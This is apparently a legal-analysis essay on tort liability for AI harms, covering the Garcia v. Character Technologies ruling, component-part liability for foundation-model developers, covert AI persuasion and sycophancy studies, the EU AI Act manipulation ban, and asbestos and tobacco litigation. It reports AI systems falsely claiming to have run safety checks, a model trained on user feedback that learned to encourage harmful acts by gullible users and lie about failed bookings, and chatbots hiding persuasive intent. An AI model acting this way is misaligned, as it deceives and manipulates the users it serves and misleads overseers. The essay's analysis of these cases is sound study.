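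Long conversations are even harder to rerun. If the model had replied differently at message 50, the user would probably have written something different at message 51, so the rest of the transcript no longer shows what would have happened. An expert could have another AI model play the user, but the jury would then be learning how that model behaves. Reruns are most useful when the model's output does the damage directly, as with the stove or a weakness in encryption. When the harm depends on persuading someone, a jury still has to use medical records, the testimony of family and friends, and whatever the person wrote to decide whether the output led the person to act.

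## When is the maker of an underlying model liable for products built on it?

A jury may find that a chatbot's output led to an injury, but the company that sold the chatbot may not have trained the model inside it. Many deployers build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company developed. The deployer is the obvious defendant, but it can usually only work around a bad disposition with filters and instructions. The developer can retrain the model, so holding the developer liable is more likely to get the disposition corrected.

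### The component-part rule

The seller of a finished product is generally responsible for defects in its parts, whoever made them. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, the maker of a part is also liable if the part was itself defective and the defect caused the harm, as when a car crashes because its brakes crack. The maker of a sound part can be liable too, if it substantially participated in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. For example, an engine maker might help design a mower in which the engine sits too close to the fuel tank. According to the Restatement's comments, giving technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation.

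*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) concludes that developers of foundation models may be liable for a defective component even if they disclaim responsibility for products built on it. One of the California Supreme Court's reasons for holding component makers liable, which Sharkey quotes, is that they may be the only companies an injured person can reach. The EU's new directive also makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product.

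### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied section 5 to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He became deeply attached to one of them and killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His therapist had not known about the app and had blamed social media. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

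The founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google substantially participated in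 integrating its technology into the app. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

Conway's reasoning about the chips seems generous to Garcia. Supplying computing power is different from helping to decide how a chatbot should talk to children, and Conway herself cited a case in which designing car seats with the carmaker did not count as substantial participation. The allegation that Google built the underlying model fits the component-part rule better.

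Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Garcia relied on internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers, and Conway thought one could infer from them that Google knew the company was distributing a defective product. She distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter had offered terrorists the same ordinary services it offered everyone, because Google's services were tailored.

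Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design and not from the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction may explain why commentators disagree about her ruling. The design choices she listed included the lack of age checks and the characters' programmed human mannerisms. Her inclusion of mannerisms helps plaintiffs who complain of a model's disposition, because mannerisms show up only in the model's words. She also found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

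The claims for failure to warn, deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and violation of a child-protection statute also survived. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the founders renew their objection that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google denied having made the app or any part of it, while Garcia's lawyer called the component-part ruling historic. No court resolved the dispute. On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Dawn reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties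 did not disclose the terms.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The News International (2026) reported that the winning bid for the app and business was $24.7 million, with a court hearing still to come. Seven awards the size of K.G.M.'s $6 million would use up almost all of the combined $44.7 million, even if the company had no other debts. Anyone with a new claim would therefore have a strong reason to pursue Google.

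### The Teflon cases

A small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants using Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down as patients chewed, and the fragments damaged the surrounding bone. When Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, hundreds of patients sued DuPont, although each implant contained only about five cents' worth of Teflon.

Federal appeals courts repeatedly ruled for DuPont. Teflon was safe in many other uses, Vitek had designed the implant, and DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make the material for medical purposes. Under the Restatement's comments, a basic raw material such as sand cannot have a defective design, although a particular batch might be contaminated. If suppliers were responsible for every use of their materials, they would have to become experts in all their customers' products.

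Lawsuits were expensive even for suppliers that won, and DuPont and others stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets most such suppliers leave a lawsuit early. They remain liable if they made or sold the implant, or if their material did not meet the agreed specifications. A court can also bring a negligent supplier back into the case after judgment, for example if the patient is unlikely to collect the full damages from anyone else.

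Two related doctrines limit a supplier's duty to warn. Under the bulk-supplier doctrine, a company that delivers a chemical by the tanker can often rely on its customer to warn the people who eventually use it. The sophisticated-purchaser doctrine protects a supplier whose customer already understands the danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court required such a supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on the customer to pass on the warning.

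### Raw material or faulty component?

Like Teflon, a foundation model has thousands of uses, and its developer cannot study all of them. If a clinic connected an ordinary chat model to an insulin pump without any check on the doses, the clinic would bear most of the blame, especially if the developer's terms prohibited medical use.

But a model involves many more design decisions than sand does. The developer chooses what to reward in training and which behavior to test for. If a model tends to report that it completed safety checks it skipped, that tendency is dangerous in a boiler-maintenance tool, a pharmacy assistant and an accounting program alike. None of these uses is strange, so the model looks like a defective component.

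Sycophancy is a harder case because it may be only irritating in a recipe app but dangerous in a therapy app. The developer could argue that the therapy company chose an unsuitable model, just as Vitek chose an unsuitable material. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had advertised the model for emotional support. DuPont, by contrast, had warned Vitek that Teflon was an industrial material.

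The sophisticated-purchaser doctrine would fit hidden misalignment badly, because a deployer cannot warn its users about a disposition that neither it nor the developer has discovered. A general notice that the model may make mistakes probably would not make the deployer aware of the specific danger. But a developer that could not reasonably have discovered the disposition would have had no duty to warn about it.

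### One disposition in a hundred products

Suppose a hundred companies build products on the model that sometimes claims to have done checks it skipped. Each product handles 50,000 tasks a month, and the failure occurs in 1 task in 10,000. That makes 5 failures a month in each product and 500 in total. Customers notice and report one in five, so each company receives 1 complaint a month.

Each deployer also receives about 20 similar complaints a month with ordinary causes, such as lost connections and users' mistakes. If these arrive at random, the monthly number typically varies by four or five, so one extra complaint a month would not stand out. Over three months, a deployer would expect 63 complaints instead of 60, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

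The developer could combine the complaints from all hundred products. Over three months it would see 6,300 instead of the normal 6,000, a difference of almost 4 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A single deployer would need 25 years to collect equally strong evidence. This assumes that the developer knows the normal complaint rate, perhaps from an earlier model, and that the deployers forward their complaints. Many might not, to protect their customers' privacy or avoid embarrassment.

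A deployer that had no reason to suspect the model has a good defense to negligence. If the product is subject to strict product liability, the deployer could still have to pay for a defect it could not detect or repair. The developer could repair the defect, but each victim sees only one failure and might never learn that there were others.

Sharkey points to section 10 of the Restatement's products liability volume, under which a seller may have to warn customers about a substantial risk that it discovers, or reasonably should have discovered, after the sale. A developer that provides its model over the internet knows who its business customers are and can reach them all quickly. It is harder to determine whether the developer reasonably should have discovered the pattern if nobody had sent it the complaints.

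### Negligence and the incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main form of tort liability for foundation models. Unlike a self-driving car, which has one main job, a foundation model can switch from tutoring to autonomous programming, and a general duty of care can apply to each role. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence better accounts for the benefits that a risky activity brings to people who do not pay for them. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for a model's harms without being able to collect the value of all its benefits, so it might withhold a model that did more good than harm.

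Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make two changes to negligence law. The first would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. The second would adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, letting a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent would benefit from both changes. Because being too encouraging is not a crime, someone who had received overly flattering advice about a business would probably benefit from neither.

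With either change, tort liability would still discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, a problem that Ramakrishnan considers inherent to it. In the example of the hundred products, a developer that combined the complaints would learn about the disposition, but its analysis could become evidence against the developer. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff cited Google employees' research on the dangers of the company's models to support her argument that Google had actual knowledge.

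Ignorance is not a complete defense, since negligence also covers what a developer should have known. But a plaintiff would have to prove what an investigation would have found, which is difficult if nobody investigated. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

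### What the deployer adds

A deployer may also change the model. Suppose the model falsely reports having done a check in 1 task in 10,000 when the deployer receives it, and in 1 in 500 after the deployer fine-tunes it on its own data. The rate is now twenty times as high, so by the formula for probability of causation, 95 percent of the failures would not have happened without the fine-tuning. An expert could establish this by running the same tasks on both versions.

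That does not necessarily make the deployer responsible for the whole increase. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce broad misalignment, and if competing models don't become misaligned when fine-tuned on the same data, the original model's fragility might be a defect. A developer that ran the fine-tuning for its customer, or helped choose the data, might also have participated in the integration.

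The "bare metal" cases concern manufacturers whose products became dangerous when someone added asbestos parts made by another company. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the family of a former sailor sued companies that had supplied valves and pumps to a Navy ship. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm caused by another company's product, even if it could foresee that customers would use the two products together. A manufacturer can be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or if it helped create the dangerous combination.

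The US Supreme Court was more favorable to plaintiffs in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which applied only to maritime law. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the part will make the combination dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realize this. Sharkey suggests by analogy that the maker of an image generator may have a duty to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the generator on child sexual abuse material. *DeVries* does not clearly support such a duty, because an image generator does not require that material to work, though there may be other good reasons for one.

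Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, weakens several of these claims. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release, which usually involves no sale, among the activities that product liability may not cover. Negligence could still apply, but the developer often doesn't know who has the model, receives few of the complaints and cannot recall the copies. A post-sale duty to warn would mean little more than posting a notice. Safeguards are also fairly easy to remove from an open model, so the developer can more plausibly blame whoever removed them, although the developer could foresee that someone would.

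### Contracts between developer and deployer

Contracts between companies often determine which one finally pays. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's legal costs and damages, and a liability cap limits what one can recover from the other. Neither prevents an injured outsider from suing the developer, since that person never signed the contract.

Suppose a deployer pays $2 million to someone injured by the model's disposition. If its contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at the previous year's fees of $40,000, the deployer bears 98 percent of the loss. If the victim sues the developer instead, an indemnity clause might let the developer recover the $2 million from the deployer. The developer would then bear the loss only if the deployer could not pay or a court refused to enforce the clause.

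In theory, deployers would then demand safer models or lower prices, which would still give the developer a reason to retrain. This could work when the problem is known and the customer is large. It is unlikely to work for hidden misalignment, because deployers can't bargain over a disposition they don't know about, and each of the hundred sees only its own few odd complaints.

### Traits that pass between models

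A product can also acquire a disposition from a model that it does not contain. AI companies often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", which is called distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait could pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student on the numbers without telling it about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

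*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the same procedure can transmit misalignment, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it can also pass new capabilities between models. A deployer could therefore read every line of its training data and find nothing wrong. A court order to produce the data would not help a plaintiff much either.

If a model shares a starting point with its teacher, that is evidence of where an inherited trait came from, but the lack of a shared starting point does not rule out the teacher as the source. In the early results, traits passed only between models with the same starting point, which would have narrowed the source of an inherited disposition to a small family of models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that teacher and student do not have to share their initial weights, training data, size or architecture.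 Transfer between different models is still substantially weaker, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*.

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. One student model named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none, compared with 9 percent before training. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but an expert who tests a product without its exact system prompt could miss a disposition that its users encounter.

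Newer methods look for the trait in the student itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes fine-tuning made to the model, without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to detect and prevent the transfer without knowing in advance which trait to look for. Such methods could help show that a student acquired a disposition in fine-tuning, but a plaintiff would still have to link it to a particular teacher. The most direct proof would be to retrain the student on data from a teacher without the trait, which requires the original student, the training settings and a suitable second teacher.

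Even then, the teacher's developer might not be liable as a component maker. Conway cited an earlier ruling that a brand-name drug company does not supply a component to a generic manufacturer just because the manufacturer copies its label. A developer could similarly argue that a competitor had copied its model's answers and that the student contained none of its product. The argument would be stronger if the competitor had collected those answers in breach of the developer's terms.

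## What happens when people never learn that an AI harmed them?

People sue a developer or a deployer only after noticing that something went wrong. A person whom an AI system quietly steers may notice nothing, because the result feels like their own opinion or choice. The developer's records, which eventually revealed the Medicare break-in, would not show whether a conversation had changed someone's mind. Researchers can detect such changes across groups by randomly assigning some people to use a slanted AI system and comparing them with people who did not use it.

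### Influence that people do not notice

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favor one side, and it suggested how to continue each sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favored social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the slant, and only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

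Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. In the first, the assistant moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale as they wrote about standardized testing in schools. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words, and that reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the second, the researchers had recorded everyone's views weeks earlier, and they saw people move away from those positions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty.

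About three quarters of the people who wrote with an AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. A more pointed warning may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, the chatbot was less persuasive to participants who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed.

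The largest trials study open persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the initial shift in their views. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one percentage point. Filling the conversation with facts worked much better, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

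AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. The AI also beat elite debaters on policy questions until the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

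In the experiment closest to an everyday consumer loss, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which the researchers had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers told it to persuade, 61.2 percent did. When they told it to persuade and hide that it was doing so, 40.7 percent did, and only about 15 percent of the shoppers in that group reported any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning to the openly persuasive version lowered the share only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

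### Flattery and the users most open to it

Sycophancy is even less likely to prompt a complaint, because people enjoy it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot that flattered them or one that didn't. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

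The unflattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's conduct as unjustified, so these figures compare flattery with criticism. The effect compared with neutral advice is probably smaller. But participants clearly preferred the flattering chatbot and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they rated the two chatbots as equally objective.

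A developer that trains on users' ratings could reward behavior that harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with a small model and simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

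The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users gullible enough to reward such answers. The model learned to recognize these users from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the training.

In another setting, the model acted as a booking assistant and learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When the researchers tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip. A traveler would discover the lie at the airport, but someone persuaded to stay home would see no reason to complain.

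Williams and colleagues' experiments used only simulated users, some of whom behaved unrealistically. The results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial models have learned it.

### From influence to a legal claim

Most of these experiments measure influence, such as a changed survey answer, a signature or a purchase, and none measures an injury in the legal sense. The donors to Save the Children gave real money, but it went to a charity and they had heard arguments for donating. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people intended to do about a conflict but did not follow the relationship afterwards. The therapy chatbot gave advice that could have injured someone, but no real user received it.

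Tort law does not treat a changed opinion as an injury, however the change came about, so a voter misled by a chatbot has no claim. Someone who never receives an apology from a friend because of a chatbot has no claim either, and probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. The EU's new product liability directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognized.

The book buyer is better placed to sue, at least in California, because consumer statutes cover purely financial losses, which negligence law rarely does. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they had paid for something they would not otherwise have bought. If a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor and their illness gets worse, they also have a legally recognized injury.

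People who don't know that an AI harmed them have to find out before the deadline to sue. The discovery rule can delay that deadline, but the clock can still start before they know they have a claim. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a case about the pregnancy drug DES, the California Supreme Court held that the limitations period starts once a person suspects, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing injured her. OpenAI could argue that anyone who took bad advice from the overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 should have become suspicious when the company announced that it was withdrawing that version, even if they never read the announcement.

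A claimant must also prove that she would have chosen differently. The formula for the probability of causation gives a rough answer here.

| | Rate without persuasion | Rate with persuasion | Probability that the AI made the difference | Users who noticed a slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying social media is good for society (Jakesch and colleagues) | 35% | 45% | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| Choosing a sponsored book, persuasive chatbot (Salvi and colleagues) | 26.8% | 61.2% | 56% | 22% |
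| Choosing a sponsored book, chatbot hiding its intent (Salvi and colleagues) | 26.8% | 40.7% | 34% | 15% |

A buyer relying only on these statistics could meet the 50 percent standard against the openly persuasive chatbot, but not against the one that hid its intent. A company that told its chatbot to be subtle would sell fewer sponsored books, but fewer buyers would suspect anything, and those who did would find it harder to prove causation.

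Damages would be small in either case. Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

Targeting makes the statistics less useful to victims. Suppose a chatbot triples the risk of a drug overdose for the most gullible 2 percent of its users and has no effect on the rest, and that both groups started with the same risk. If a gullible user overdosed, the probability that the chatbot caused it is 67 percent. But a study of all users would find a relative risk of only 1.04, which implies a probability of about 4 percent. An expert would have to know which group to examine, and a victim might be reluctant to testify that she belonged to it.

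In federal court, a claimant must show a concrete harm even if a statute gives her a right to damages. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent businesses reports containing the false alert for 1,853 of them, and the Supreme Court held that these people could sue over it. The other 6,332 could not sue, because TransUnion had kept the same alert in their files but had not sent it to anyone in the period at issue. The majority noted that there was no evidence that they knew about the alerts, and that many of them would first learn of their supposed injury when they received a check for it.

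Someone who uses a model with a harmful disposition that has not yet affected her is in much the same position as those 6,332 people. The book buyer's position is different because even a small loss of money is a concrete harm. The rule doesn't bind state courts, where most tort suits belong, but it limits what Congress could achieve by giving people a right to sue over covert manipulation itself.

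### Job applicants and group statistics

People can sometimes sue over a wrong that none of them could see alone, as a case about automated hiring shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used software from Workday, a human-resources company. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

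In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its hiring software. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had said in a filing that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through the software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

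Suppose a screening tool passes 20 percent of younger applicants on to an interview and 14 percent of equally qualified older ones. A rejected older applicant learns almost nothing about the bias from the rejection, since the tool also rejects four out of five younger applicants. By the same formula, the probability that the tool's bias caused that applicant's rejection is only 7 percent. But with 2,000 applicants in each group, the difference in pass rates is about five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

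An ordinary negligence claim would fail at 7 percent. Discrimination law is more favorable to plaintiffs, because a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The company can still defend the practice, for example by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A collective age-discrimination suit can also make other applicants aware of a possible claim, because the court can have a notice sent to them, and they can then decide whether to join.

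Few of these advantages carry over to persuasion. A rejected applicant knows that a decision was made, and one company's records hold the results for thousands of applicants, along with dates that suggest their ages. A flattering chatbot's records don't show what the user did afterward, such as whether they apologized or saw a doctor. Even in hiring, the method works only for traits that someone thinks to compare. If a model marked an applicant down for once taking sick leave, the method would help only if an expert checked for that.

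### How much does hidden influence matter?

People may not notice an influence because it is small. The best evidence for this is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

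Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, the stealth shift would be about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open shift would be 21 points. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to the chatbot's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention.

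This is good evidence that fears of secret political persuasion by chatbots are exaggerated. It applies less well to shopping and advice, because users raise those subjects themselves and a sycophantic model can flatter them in almost any conversation. The same platform produced a larger effect when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with it. A version with a favorable slant moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

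A stronger objection is that influence need not be an injury. Advertisers, newspapers and friends change people's minds, often without people noticing, and the law mostly permits this. Someone persuaded by a good argument to support a basic income has lost nothing, and most of the readers who kept their sponsored books were apparently content.

This objection seems right about most political persuasion and most of the books. It fails where the influence leads to a loss that a court would recognize if the victim knew the cause, such as an untreated illness or an unnecessarily expensive mortgage. The harm that tort law misses is therefore much smaller than the total influence, and none of these experiments measures that harm.

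### The European ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

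The last condition, significant harm, excludes many cases. The chatbot that hid its sales pitch probably meets all the others, but buying the wrong e-book isn't a significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions important effects on health or financial interests and says that harm can accumulate over time, so a chatbot that steered the same person into bad purchases for years might qualify. It is less clear whether small losses to millions of separate people would qualify.

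The therapy chatbot is a stronger case, since encouraging drug use is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would not have to wait for an overdose, as a tort claimant would, or show that the company intended the harm. The European Commission recognizes in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for example by exploiting human feedback. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people fits the case less well, because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, not gullibility.

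National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce the ban. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems developed by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the Act itself gives victims no compensation.

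An authority can investigate without a complaint, which matters when no victim knows of the harm, but it still has to know what to look for. If inspectors tested the therapy chatbot with 50 randomly chosen user profiles, there would be a 36 percent chance that none came from the gullible 2 percent of users, and the chatbot would then appear to give everyone good advice.

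## What do tobacco, asbestos and lead paint show about late liability?

Asbestos, tobacco and lead paint injured large numbers of people who could not see or trace the harm at the time, but companies that sold these products eventually paid after victims and governments took them to court. If AI follows the same course, companies will eventually be held liable for harms from hidden misalignment, but the liability may come too late to influence the people who train the models.

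| | Asbestos | Tobacco | Lead paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence of harm | 1930 | 1950 | 1904 |
| First suits against makers | 1966 | 1954 | 1987 |
| First lasting recovery | 1973 | 2001 | 2019 |
| First very large payment | 1988 | 1998 | 2019 |
| Years from evidence to suit | 36 | 4 | 83 |
| Years from suit to lasting recovery | 7 | 47 | 32 |
| Years from evidence to large payment | 58 | 48 | 115 |

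The tobacco recovery went to an individual smoker after the states had settled, while the lead paint recovery went to local governments. The starting dates are debatable. They are 1904 for lead paint, when an Australian doctor traced children's lead poisoning to household paint; 1930 for asbestos, when a British government report described widespread lung disease among asbestos textile workers; and 1950 for tobacco, when British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer. If the case against asbestos became convincing only with Irving Selikoff's studies of insulation workers in the 1960s, the wait for a lasting recovery was about a decade, not 43 years.

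Liability was delayed at different stages for the three products. Asbestos workers took decades to sue but then won fairly quickly. Smokers sued almost at once but went unpaid for most of half a century. Lead paint lawsuits were slow both to begin and to succeed.

### Asbestos and mesothelioma

Tens of millions of Americans were exposed to asbestos at work. According to a 2005 study of the litigation by RAND, a research organization, plaintiffs' lawyers found evidence that several major manufacturers had known of the dangers as early as the 1930s and concealed them from their employees. Symptoms took about 40 years to appear.

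The breakthrough was *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel had installed insulation for more than 30 years before he developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. He died before the trial. A federal appeals court held the manufacturers strictly liable. It also held them jointly and severally liable, so his widow could collect the whole award from any one of them without separating the effects of each company's fibers.

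Mesothelioma has almost no known cause other than asbestos, which makes it the standard example of a signature disease. Because the diagnosis itself points to the source, a mesothelioma patient could skip most of the argument about specific causation. A 1982 projection that RAND discusses put deaths from asbestos-related cancers between 1965 and 2029 at about 432,000. Only 31 percent of these were from mesothelioma, and more than half were from lung cancer, which has other causes. Lung cancer victims probably benefited from the law, evidence and experienced lawyers that the clearer cases had helped to produce.

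By the mid-1980s, law firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants were also screening workers for signs of exposure and filing hundreds of claims together. Defendants often settled a whole group, including the weak claims, because fighting each claim would have cost more. Grouping made it worthwhile for lawyers to bring claims they would not have pursued individually, but it also brought in many people who were not yet ill.

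By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, and plaintiffs had named at least 8,400 defendants. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. After both sides' legal costs, claimants kept about $30 billion, or 42 cents of each dollar spent. That averages roughly $41,000 per person.

RAND counted at least 73 bankruptcies among asbestos defendants by mid-2004, half of them since 2000. Victims of a bankrupt company usually have to claim from a trust, and many trusts pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value. The trust for victims of Johns-Manville, once the leading defendant, opened in 1988 and by 2001 had cut its payments to 5 percent of that value. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies that had played a much smaller part. RAND points out that this weakens deterrence, because managers who think liability has little to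 do with their own conduct have no reason to change that conduct.

### Tobacco and the cost of suing

Smokers' suits failed mainly for reasons other than proof of causation. In 1964, the Surgeon General's first report on smoking estimated that the average male smoker was nine or ten times as likely as a nonsmoker to develop lung cancer. By the formula for the probability of causation, a relative risk of 10 means a 90 percent chance that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer. Yet *Regulatory Efforts*, a chapter of a later Surgeon General's report, cites a count of 808 suits against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1984, in which no plaintiff received any money.

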